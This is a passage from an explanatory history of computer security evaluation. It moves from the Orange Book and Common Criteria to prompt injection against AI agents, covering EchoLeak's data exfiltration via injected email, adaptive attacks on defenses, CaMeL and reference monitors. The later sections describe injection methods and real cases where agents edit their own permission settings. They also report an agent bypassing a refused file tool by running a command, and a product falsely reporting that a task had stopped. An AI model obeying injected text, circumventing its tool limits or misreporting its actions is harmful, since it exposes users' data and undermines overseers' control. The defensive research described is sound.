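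The fourth of the six milestones, graded criteria issued by an authority, came in August 1983, more than 16 years after Ware's conference session and about nine years after MITRE's laboratory kernel. The fifth, a product certified at a high grade, followed in 1985.

### Features and assurance in one package

Each class required both a set of features and a degree of assurance, so a system with only C2's features was rated C2 even if its manufacturer had proved its design.

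Schell's procurement officers were the main reason for this. A supporter of the scheme told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers who "don't understand what goes into a B2" still "know what to do with it". The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) adds that evaluators who see many products of the same class get quicker at judging them, and that manufacturers can aim at a few targets and spread the cost over more customers. It also argues that a fixed package protects inexperienced buyers from foolish combinations, such as elaborate access controls with no record of who used them.

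The drawback was that a system could be very strong in one respect and get no credit for it. SDC had built KVM, a security kernel for IBM mainframes, and the 1982 draft listed it as a candidate for A1. KVM divided one computer into several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. Its kernel kept the virtual machines apart but could not distinguish individual users' actions inside them, so it could not control each person's access to files, as even C1 required. Schaefer concludes that KVM would have received a D, the same rating as a system with almost no security.

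Specialists in Europe, particularly in Britain, objected that the package ruled out simple products with high assurance. A small device that only passes data from an unclassified network to a secret one, for example, might be simple enough to prove correct, but it has no files for users to share and no need for most of the other features the upper classes required. To reach A1 under the Orange Book, a manufacturer had to build something large and then prove properties of it. The European critics thought this was partly why proofs had been so difficult, and the size of the SCOMP and VAX kernels supports their view.

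In 1990, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint draft, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), that graded features and assurance separately. Five of its feature grades roughly matched the features required for Orange Book classes C1 to B3, and five more covered matters the Orange Book had neglected, such as keeping data accurate and services running. Assurance had its own scale, from E1 to E6. Even with only the first five feature grades, there were 30 possible combinations of features and assurance, compared with six Orange Book classes above D. The Americans had feared this sort of confusion, but a buyer who understood both scales could learn more from two grades than from one.

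The US centre also helped create its competitor by refusing to evaluate foreign manufacturers' products. American companies that sold in Europe then faced a second evaluation there, and some were reluctant to show their designs to foreign officials.

The National Research Council's committee favoured somewhat looser packages, and its most telling example was networking. As of 1991, the centre had not rated any computer with network software included. An owner who connected a rated computer to a network was running security-critical software that nobody had evaluated, and the rating no longer formally applied.

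### RACF, named objects and paperwork

The centre evaluated products for free. Its staff reviewed the manufacturer's proposal, commented during development, analysed the design, then tested the product and tried to break into it. For legal reasons, they avoided telling manufacturers how to fix the flaws they found.

One of the first results surprised the centre as much as it surprised IBM. RACF was a package that added security controls to IBM's main operating system. The 1982 draft had named it as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1, a rating no other product ever received. Lipner remembers people at the time saying the reason was that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought erasing the old data would slow the machine too much. (CTSS had once leaked its passwords through leftover data in memory.) Schaefer blames the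 activity log, which IBM let customers turn off to gain speed. Both may have counted against RACF. ACF2, a competing package, received a C2 at about the same time.

RACF's failure at least had a basis in the published text. Other disputes arose because the text was unclear. For a C2 rating, a system had to control access to "named objects", with files and programs as examples. The people who wrote this requirement had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but the text didn't make clear whether the phrase included the channels that running programs use to send each other messages. If it did, a manufacturer had to add permissions and activity records to every such channel in a product that might already have thousands of users. Manufacturers and evaluators argued about questions like this on an electronic forum that accumulated more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and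 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Evaluators first asked the Orange Book's authors what they had meant, but the authors disagreed. The centre then treated its rulings as a kind of case law, with drafts, comments and reviews. A ruling could take from weeks to years. Meanwhile, a manufacturer might have to choose between two designs without knowing which would pass, and changing it later could be extremely expensive. The rulings also tended to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". Schaefer recalls manufacturers abandoning projects because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

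Paperwork grew in a similar way. As written, the C2 and B1 requirements called for little design documentation beyond a general account of how the system protected itself and a description of how its parts connected. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more, saying they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. Commercial developers often kept incomplete or outdated design documents, so manufacturers hired people to write new ones. The evaluators read these documents, but the programmers didn't use them, and they were written too late to improve the design of the finished products.

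But the evaluators had a reasonable case. As the National Research Council points out, they could not test a large system exhaustively, and nobody could prove one correct from the policy down to the hardware. They had to rely on indirect evidence, such as how carefully the developers had worked and documented what they did. Two identical products could therefore deserve different ratings if only one came with good records. Many evaluators were also recent graduates, because experienced developers of secure systems were scarce and usually preferred to build things. Cautious, inexperienced evaluators will probably ask for more documentation when a rule is unclear.

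### "C2 by '92"

By 1990 few products had ratings above C2. Multics and SCOMP were still the only general-purpose systems at B2 or above, though a secure product for local networks had also reached B2. Three products had B1 ratings. The centre had completed twelve evaluations at C2, including some for successive versions of the same product.

The government had meanwhile lowered its target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted this target with the slogan "C2 by '92". The figures in the table come from Lipner's counts.

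| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984–1990 | Evaluations completed, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

The average rose from just under three evaluations a year to seven. The highest count was 17, in 1994, so a large part of the increase came after the slogan's deadline. The number of different products grew less than the table suggests, especially at B1, because the table counts each new version separately. The later ratings at B2 and above included several for versions of SCOMP and two for the secure version of Xenix that IBM had given away. Lipner knows of no new project that aimed for B2 or above after the policy changed.

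At C2 the policy needed little enforcement. Most manufacturers put their standard operating system through the evaluation, so an agency would have had difficulty buying one without a rating. But the rating did not necessarily apply to a system as offices used it. In the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT covered only machines with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled, and probably few offices wanted to use it that way.

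The retreat to C2 also reflected doubts about mandatory controls, which commercial customers had turned out not to want. The Naval Research Laboratory found in an experiment that even a military email system was almost unusable under the Bell–LaPadula rules, and difficult to use securely. Someone answering a mixture of secret and unclassified messages constantly needs to move information between them, which the rules are meant to prevent. Exempting trusted programs from the rules made such systems usable but weakened the mathematical argument for trusting the systems.

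### Three participants' verdicts

Lipner judged in 2015 that the Orange Book's "negatives appear to outweigh the positives". He credits it with making manufacturers aware of security and starting a practice of evaluation that later became international. But he thinks it drew researchers and manufacturers into dead ends, including mandatory controls, the formal models behind them, and excessive documentation. The government was too small a customer to change how manufacturers built their products, and even government buyers did not value the changes it asked for.

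Schaefer agrees about much of what went wrong, particularly the slow rulings, but still thinks the centre was right to publish the criteria and to insist on a few fixed classes. Manufacturers would not have built secure systems without a published standard. He blames the failure largely on execution. There were too few experienced evaluators, the glossary was an afterthought, and the writers of the criteria never recorded that they considered some requirements much more important than others. He believes more products might have reached A1 if they had.

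Schell based his case for the scheme on the needs of procurement officers, but Schaefer's own memories count against the scheme. After Multics received a B2 rating, one officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system, because only Multics could qualify and the request would be anticompetitive. Other buyers demanded an A1 system although all the intended users had clearances and a B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for an A2 system, a rating that did not exist. Schaefer also could not persuade the centre's director or most of its office heads to use the products they were rating.

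None of the three was a neutral observer. Schell and Schaefer ran the centre's technical work. Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, then saw evaluation from the manufacturers' side at DEC, where he cancelled the VAX kernel. He later led a different approach to security at Microsoft.

The evidence on the higher classes favours Lipner. The centre completed only 15 evaluations at B2 or above in 15 years, including repeats. Better evaluators would have helped, but they could not have created customers. C2 is harder to judge. Its main features, such as logins, file permissions and activity records, are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. Faigin (2013) argues in *Musings on a Book of Orange* that "C2 by '92" was one reason Windows NT had stronger security than Windows 98, and today's Windows descends from NT. A participant from the 1980s,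 replying to Faigin, calls the evaluated products a failure but thinks engineers learned about security from the process and took that knowledge from company to company. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured it.

### The Common Criteria and the commercial route

Manufacturers had good reason to want one evaluation that every country would accept. Talks began in the early 1990s, and in 1999 governments signed up to the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. By the time Lipner wrote, 17 countries evaluated products under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results.

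The Common Criteria were a version of the menu that Schell had defeated in 1982. They mostly follow the European approach of separating features from assurance, though governments or groups of buyers can still combine the two in a "protection profile", a set of requirements for one kind of product. Schaefer considers the result bloated and confusing, because buyers have to compare many slightly different profiles.

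Separating the two scales did little to improve the evaluations. Evaluators still demanded extensive design documents and issued frequent rulings. From the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products as a business, and they showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This was more damaging than the complaints about delay, because it suggested that even a prompt evaluation might be worth little. Some national authorities began to question the process as early as 2005. They eventually concluded that examining designs in detail had brought no benefit, and moved towards narrow lists of features with specified tests.

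In March 2014 the US authority, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test specific features instead. The revision history of NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) lists a major rewrite in 2015 and several updates since. The Orange Book's central purpose had been the evaluation of whole operating systems, which the US government gave up a little over 30 years after the book was published.

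Mainstream products became more secure by other means. Outside researchers kept finding flaws, and manufacturers fixed them and looked for ways to avoid repeating the same mistakes. At Microsoft, Lipner created the Security Development Lifecycle, a company-wide process that makes security part of developing every product, and led the team behind it for many years. The National Research Council's committee had recommended something similar in 1991. It suggested reviewing the design early, releasing the product, then tracking and fixing flaws found in use. This approach is closer to penetrate and patch than the Anderson panel would have liked, although a manufacturer that changes its tools and habits can prevent flaws that nobody has found yet. It also avoided the delay that had made highly rated systems obsolete before they went on sale. Customers got the improvements in products they were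 already buying, but not the assurance that A1 was meant to provide.

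## Prompt injection and the patching of agents, since 2022

AI companies have treated prompt injection much as manufacturers came to treat flaws in ordinary software, by fixing what outside researchers find. But prompt injection arises from how language models take in text, and no single repair can remove it.

### From a prank to a remote attack

In September 2022, users of applications built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, began posting examples of how to override a developer's instructions. These applications combined the developer's instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, with whatever the user typed. If the user typed a new instruction instead of a sentence, the model often followed it. Simon Willison named this prompt injection, after SQL injection. Researchers soon showed that such text could replace an application's task or make the application reveal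 its developer's hidden instructions.

Prompt injection did limited damage while the person injecting the text was also the user. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could be someone else. Chatbots had begun to search the web and read documents, so an attacker could leave instructions where a model was likely to find them. They called this indirect prompt injection and tested it on Bing Chat, a new Microsoft chatbot that could read the page open in the user's browser. Even instructions the user couldn't see on the page affected its answers.

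They also considered what attackers could do once models had more tools. An assistant that reads and sends email could give away private data, or spread the malicious message like a computer worm by forwarding it to other people's assistants. Much of their evidence came from demonstrations without measured success rates, but they had described a weakness in a whole kind of system. Agents therefore reached the first of the six milestones less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, when few people used agents, whereas shared computers had taken five and a half years. The early warning did not noticeably slow the launch of new products.

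### One stream of text

A language model has no equivalent of the Multics processor's protection against executing data, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. Developers mark where the user's request ends and an email begins, but the marks are part of the same sequence. Although the model is trained to treat text between certain marks differently, nothing in its architecture prevents an instruction in the email from affecting its output.

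A warning in the prompt has the same weakness. A developer might tell an email assistant to ignore any instructions in the messages it reads, but that warning is just more text, competing for influence with everything else in the sequence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that early developers switched off features with a short line in the prompt, and attackers wrote a line that switched them back on. A more careful warning stops crude attacks, but an attacker's text doesn't have to contradict the warning, because it can look like ordinary information that the user's task depends on.

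An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because tool documentation consists of instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such an agent to a program that loads new code while it is running. Web browsers constantly load new code too, but they restrict each script according to the site it came from. An agent usually has no reliable way to tell where an instruction came from or to limit what the instruction can affect.

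### How EchoLeak worked

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. It read both internal and external messages, and it could retrieve anything the user had permission to open.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for the model. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The instructions could then lead the model to put information from those documents into a web address in its answer. The user's software loaded the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, stresses that the victim did not have to open the email or click a link.

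Microsoft had defenses along this path. It screened incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers and limited which sites the software could load content from. The researchers found a gap in each. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had affected none of them.

The repair closed this route, but Copilot still had to read strangers' emails while it had access to confidential documents, because that was the product's purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues include a data leak from Microsoft's Copilot in their 11 case studies and classify it as a failure of least privilege, complete mediation and control over information flow. Saltzer and Schroeder had published the first two principles 50 years earlier, and Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down addresses information flow. A system that enforced the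 ban would have stopped the assistant from sending anything to an outside address after it had opened a confidential file.

### Training, screening and asking

Developers have three main defenses in or around the model, apart from warnings in the prompt.

Developers can train the model to rank its sources. They train it on many examples in which a document or a tool's output contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and they give it a better score for following the request. They often call the ranking an instruction hierarchy, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's below them and retrieved text at the bottom. The trained model has a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but this is weaker than a rule that the software enforces.

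A second defense is a classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a piece of text is an attack. It can screen what the agent reads or check the agent's actions before the runtime carries them out. Anthropic does both in "auto mode", now the default setting of its coding agent Claude Code, so an attacker has to get past two classifiers. Classifiers are easy to add to an existing product, but many working injections look like routine office notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them all would also block a good deal of real work.

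The developer can also make the agent ask its user before it does anything sensitive. This helps only if the user reads the request and can tell that something is wrong. Someone who approves dozens of harmless actions a day will probably approve a harmful one too, especially if it looks like part of the task. Christodorescu and colleagues identify a human weak link in two of their 11 cases. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability covers this problem. Auto mode addresses it by having a classifier make many of the decisions, which leaves the user fewer requests to review, but the classifier is another model that can make mistakes.

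### When attackers adapt

Researchers used to test these defenses mainly against fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could adapt to them. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot.

Most of the attacks were automated. A program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they also let the program see how confident the classifiers were. In a separate online competition, more than 500 people attacked some of the same defenses by hand.

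On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, warnings and similar measures in the prompt held the success rate of fixed attacks to as low as 1 per cent. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported rate of 2 per cent on the same tasks. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
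| MetaSecAlign | trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | screen text with a classifier | above 90% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tests differed between them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

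Nasr and colleagues concluded that failing to break a defense in a test never proves it robust. The Anderson panel had said much the same about tiger teams in 1972. Nasr and colleagues still thought classifiers were useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also drew a lesson from image recognition, where training models on a fixed set of attacks had failed, but continually generating new attacks against the current model during training had produced some real resistance.

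Their criticism has affected how at least one company tests its products. Anthropic now cites their paper when it warns that fixed tests give a false sense of security, and it publishes how its products perform against attackers who refine their attempts.

### The rates in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures are in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 report on tests of the model. One set of results comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on many different models.

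A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 1.0 per cent of cases. The rate at 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the others. Skilled people wrote the attacks in this benchmark, but it is a fixed collection.

For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. A third test covered agents that use a web browser. It used attacks that had worked on an older Claude model, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 without and then with Anthropic's added safeguards against injection.

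| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 31 of 40, then 18 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 38 of 40, then 36 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 2 of 14, then 2 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64%, then 0% | 10 of 110, then 0 |

The two coding results show how much a rate depends on the attacker. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93 per cent on the same 40 scenarios. A low rate may therefore mean that a model is resistant or that nobody has attacked it well enough yet.

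Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the stronger coding test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a classifier to send Opus 4.8 any requests that might help with cyberattacks, and about 64 per cent of the requests in the test went there. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those attacks may have been easier to resist. The safeguard against cyberattacks had increased exposure to prompt injection, an interaction as easy to overlook as the one that caused the CTSS login leak.

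OpenAI's figures show that its models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent in October 2026 for resisting direct injection but 97.13 per cent for indirect injection. If that score is the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure matters more for agents, because their attackers are usually strangers who never talk to the model.

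All these numbers date quickly. By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already reviewing the system card for Fable 5.1's successor.

### What a rate per attempt leaves out

VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so ten attempts should succeed at least once in 86 per cent of cases. The reported rate was only 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards, so the attempts were evidently not independent. Attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios, while in others every attempt failed, and the average success rate does not show this difference.

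The same problem arises when an attacker makes one attempt on each of many people. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an email to a thousand assistants would compromise one of them on average. But if the assistants all run the same model, an email will probably either work on many of them or fail on nearly all. The attacker can also test drafts on a private copy of the product before sending one.

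Anthropic argues that its hardest tests exaggerate the danger because real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. This is reasonable, but attackers need less knowledge than it suggests. Gray Swan found enough attacks that worked on many models to fill a benchmark, and the attacks in the browsing test still worked on newer models when Anthropic switched off the safeguards.

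### Does the attacker need only one success?

Some uses can tolerate an occasional successful injection. If an agent summarises public web pages and cannot send anything, an attacker gains little beyond a bad summary. A small company's email assistant may have more to lose, but criminals who write to thousands of companies will mostly use low-effort attacks, which training and classifiers stop best. Ware had expected civilian buyers to reason like this. People already accept imperfect spam filters and employees whom a good liar can fool.

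The objection is that an attacker chooses which text to send, so a failure rate measured over ordinary attacks is a poor guide to the worst one. In August 2025 the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025).

The tests of late 2026 suggest that models have become much harder to attack since Schneier wrote this, but they do not refute him. Even with Anthropic's safeguards on, the stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios. The test was deliberately generous to the attacker, but the owner of a valuable target still has little reason to rely on the model's resistance alone. An agent that can pay invoices or publish software needs limits that hold after an injection has succeeded, and only controls outside the model can provide them.

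### Penetrate and patch, with statistics

AI companies' work on prompt injection resembles penetrate and patch. Contestants attack a model in a competition, the developer trains against the attacks they found or adds a classifier, and contestants in the next competition find different attacks. The fix for EchoLeak was an ordinary software patch, and attackers could still look for other routes.

Retraining a model on known injections, however, may also help it resist injections that were not in the training set, whereas each repair to the CTSS password leaks could close only one hole. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in all its injection tests, including the browsing test, whose scenarios the company kept out of training. Such improvement can make many attacks at once too hard to be worthwhile, even if some still succeed. The Anderson panel estimated that repairing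 known flaws one at a time had barely made attacks harder.

Retraining is also less dependable than a patch. A programmer who corrects a faulty check can often confirm that the fault is gone, but a retrained model may still follow the same malicious text one time in a thousand. The next model may also lose the gains. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. In the coding tests, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the stronger version of Shade better than Opus 5 did when neither had added safeguards. A company that changes its agent's model therefore has to test the agent again, even if the new model is more capable and the other software stays the same.

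## Reference monitors for AI agents

A monitor written in ordinary code outside the model could apply the same rules whichever model the agent uses, unlike a model's trained resistance to injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that builders treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a user's program, and control what the agent does. The monitor refuses a forbidden action whether an attacker has tricked the model, the model has made a mistake, or the model is pursuing the wrong goal.

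Under this proposal, every request to read a file, run a command, send a message or change stored data passes through a reference monitor, which checks it against a policy. The model is outside the trusted computing base, which consists of the monitor, the policy, the host's operating system and the software that isolates the agent.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

Largely the same group had laid the groundwork in the 2025 paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, which matched 11 real attacks to five classical principles. They classified all 11 as breaking secure information flow, meaning that sensitive data reached an untrusted destination or untrusted text reached a trusted place. Six also broke least privilege, three broke complete mediation, two broke the rule that nobody can tamper with the trusted computing base, and two exploited human error. The exercise shows that the old principles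 describe these attacks well, but it can't show how many attacks the principles would have prevented, because the researchers chose the cases and classified them afterwards.

One attack targeted Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. The file listed the commands Amp could run without asking, so injected text could lead the agent to add commands to the list. A clerk's program that writes the missing permission into the monitor's table defeats the monitor in the same way. In another case, Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands that could send data out. The check worked as designed, but the list of harmless commands wrongly included a network test that could carry a little data to an outside server. The designers of security kernels had the same difficulty with covert channels.

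The authors worried most about the "probabilistic" trusted computing base of an agent that relies on its own model to enforce the rules. They called building provable defenses on such a base "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task". The 2026 proposal avoids this problem by moving the model out of the base. However, several of the fixes the authors suggested for the 11 attacks require judging text, such as deciding whether a web page is trustworthy, and developers usually use another model for that.

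### CaMeL on an email task

In 2023 Simon Willison outlined a design with two language models. One plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) built on this design and introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts clearly.

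Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's new address in this week's email and send him the budget notes.

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which searches the mail, extracts an address, fetches the notes and sends them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails it finds in a variable and never shows them to the planning model.
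3. The second model, which CaMeL keeps in quarantine, reads the emails and returns a single value in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted. The notes carry a list of the colleagues who may read them.
5. Before the program sends the message, a policy checks the call. The policy is a Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

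If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the latest invoices, the assistant will not forward them, however persuasive the email is, because the program has no step for doing so and the quarantined model cannot add one.

A subtler email might claim that Bob's address has changed and give the attacker's address. The quarantined model may well return it, and the program would then send the notes to the attacker. Only the policy can prevent this, by denying the call because the address isn't on the list of people who may read the notes. Like the Bell–LaPadula ban on writing down, the policy compares labels without judging whether the text is convincing. But it would also reject Bob's real new address unless somebody had already added it to the list.

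### What a fixed plan costs

Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL prevents vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to other agents'. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) ran it on AgentDojo's 97 office tasks with no attacks and got much worse results. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 82.7 per cent of the tasks without a defense and 38.0 per cent with CaMeL. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the figures were 87.0 and 40.4 per cent. Hardly any attacks succeeded against CaMeL with either model.

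Hempel and colleagues were testing a rival system, and they enforced CaMeL's policies with nobody available to approve a blocked action. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies and told the planning model in advance what format each tool's results would have. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL therefore does lower success rates, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the set-up and may well shrink as models get better at planning.

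Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent fixed its plan before it read any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool if it turns out to need one halfway through a task, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model included that call in the original plan.

CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses the fixed plan to check the program before the agent calls any tool. It translates the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. For example, a company might require the incident team's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path skips the approval, the planning model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, but it finds problems before a long task begins instead of at the last step.

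Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the best unprotected agents. An attacker could not add a step to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took, for instance by disguising an advertisement as the cookie notice that the plan expected. A policy is little help here, because the action is only a click at a point on the screen, and the effect of the click depends on what is displayed at that point.

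Another gap appears when agents give each other work. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database thus reached a planning model as trusted text, and the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This happened even though all three agents were running CaMeL and followed its rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents pass instructions and data separately, which reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

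These evaluations all used benchmarks or staged tasks. Products on the market rely on simpler checks, such as approval prompts, sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) and hooks, which let a customer's own code inspect a tool call before it runs. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies policies and approvals to agents, comes closer to a general monitor. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing design, points out that the toolkit runs in the same process as the agents it governs. Microsoft itself describes the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

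### 116 mechanisms

Li and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out what agent products lack. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating systems textbooks, so that the list would not be limited to problems agent researchers had already noticed. They then looked for a counterpart to each in the documentation and source code of five widely used agents and in research published since 2022.

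| Label | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | works essentially as it does in an operating system, so existing defenses carry over | 11 |
| Degraded | the function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | they found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | works so differently that the old reasoning fails, such as an activity log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |

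These four labels account for all 116 mechanisms. A fifth label, "novel", covers nine problems that have no equivalent in an operating system and are evidently additions to the textbook list. One is that tokens, the units of text a model processes, cost money, so an attacker who wastes them also runs up a bill.

Li and colleagues applied the three requirements for a reference monitor to decide whether a protection was intact or degraded. A rule that exists only in the prompt meets none of them, so they labelled it degraded. Of the 11 intact mechanisms, seven are functions, such as reading files, and four are protections, all at the boundary between the agent and its host computer.

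Li and colleagues based most of the labels on argument rather than observation. For 84 mechanisms, they relied on their own analysis of the documents and designs. They had published evidence for ten and ran experiments on 25, including three of those ten.

### Thirteen experiments

The experiments tested the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all running on the same OpenAI model inside isolated containers. In some runs, a script replaced the model and attempted the forbidden action, which tested the surrounding software rather than whether the model would attempt the action. In others, the model itself chose what to do, usually in five runs per test.

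Some experiments showed that the products mostly enforce their limits in individual tools, so an agent can often get round a refusal by using a different tool. One product's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but in all five runs, with no attacker involved, the model used a command to write the file there. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. The products' built-in web tools checked which computer they were contacting, but ordinary commands did not. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could edit their own settings.

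A second group examined the records an agent relies on later. When the researchers inserted a forged entry into a saved session, all three products loaded it as a message from the user. Agents treated notes from one session as instructions in the next, and the text of a deleted note remained in the session record. A false date in a file had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the computer's clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

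The rest concerned control over running work. When an agent handed work to a second agent, the second had all the first one's permissions in each of 45 runs. One product reported that it had stopped a task that was still running. None of the products offered a way to limit how much memory a task could use.

Some results were reassuring. Two products use a separate model to approve actions, and both blocked the action whenever that model failed to return a valid answer. Only one built-in file tool checked whether somebody else had changed a file in the meantime, yet the real model preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs. But that result depended on the model's behavior, and a different model might overwrite the edit.

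The results matched the analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms and made the description more precise for seven. The other two changed from missing to degraded. The documentation had suggested that agents could not identify a running process or the sender of a message, but all three products attach some identifier to each, though others cannot rely on it.

The researchers labeled 65 mechanisms "missing" because they found no counterpart in the material they searched, which doesn't prove that none exists. When they tested 25 of their labels, two changed. They calculate that if the 84 untested labels changed at the same rate, about seven would change, and at least 58 of the 116 mechanisms, or half, would still be missing. But they chose to test mechanisms whose status the documents left unclear, so the error rate among the others may be different.

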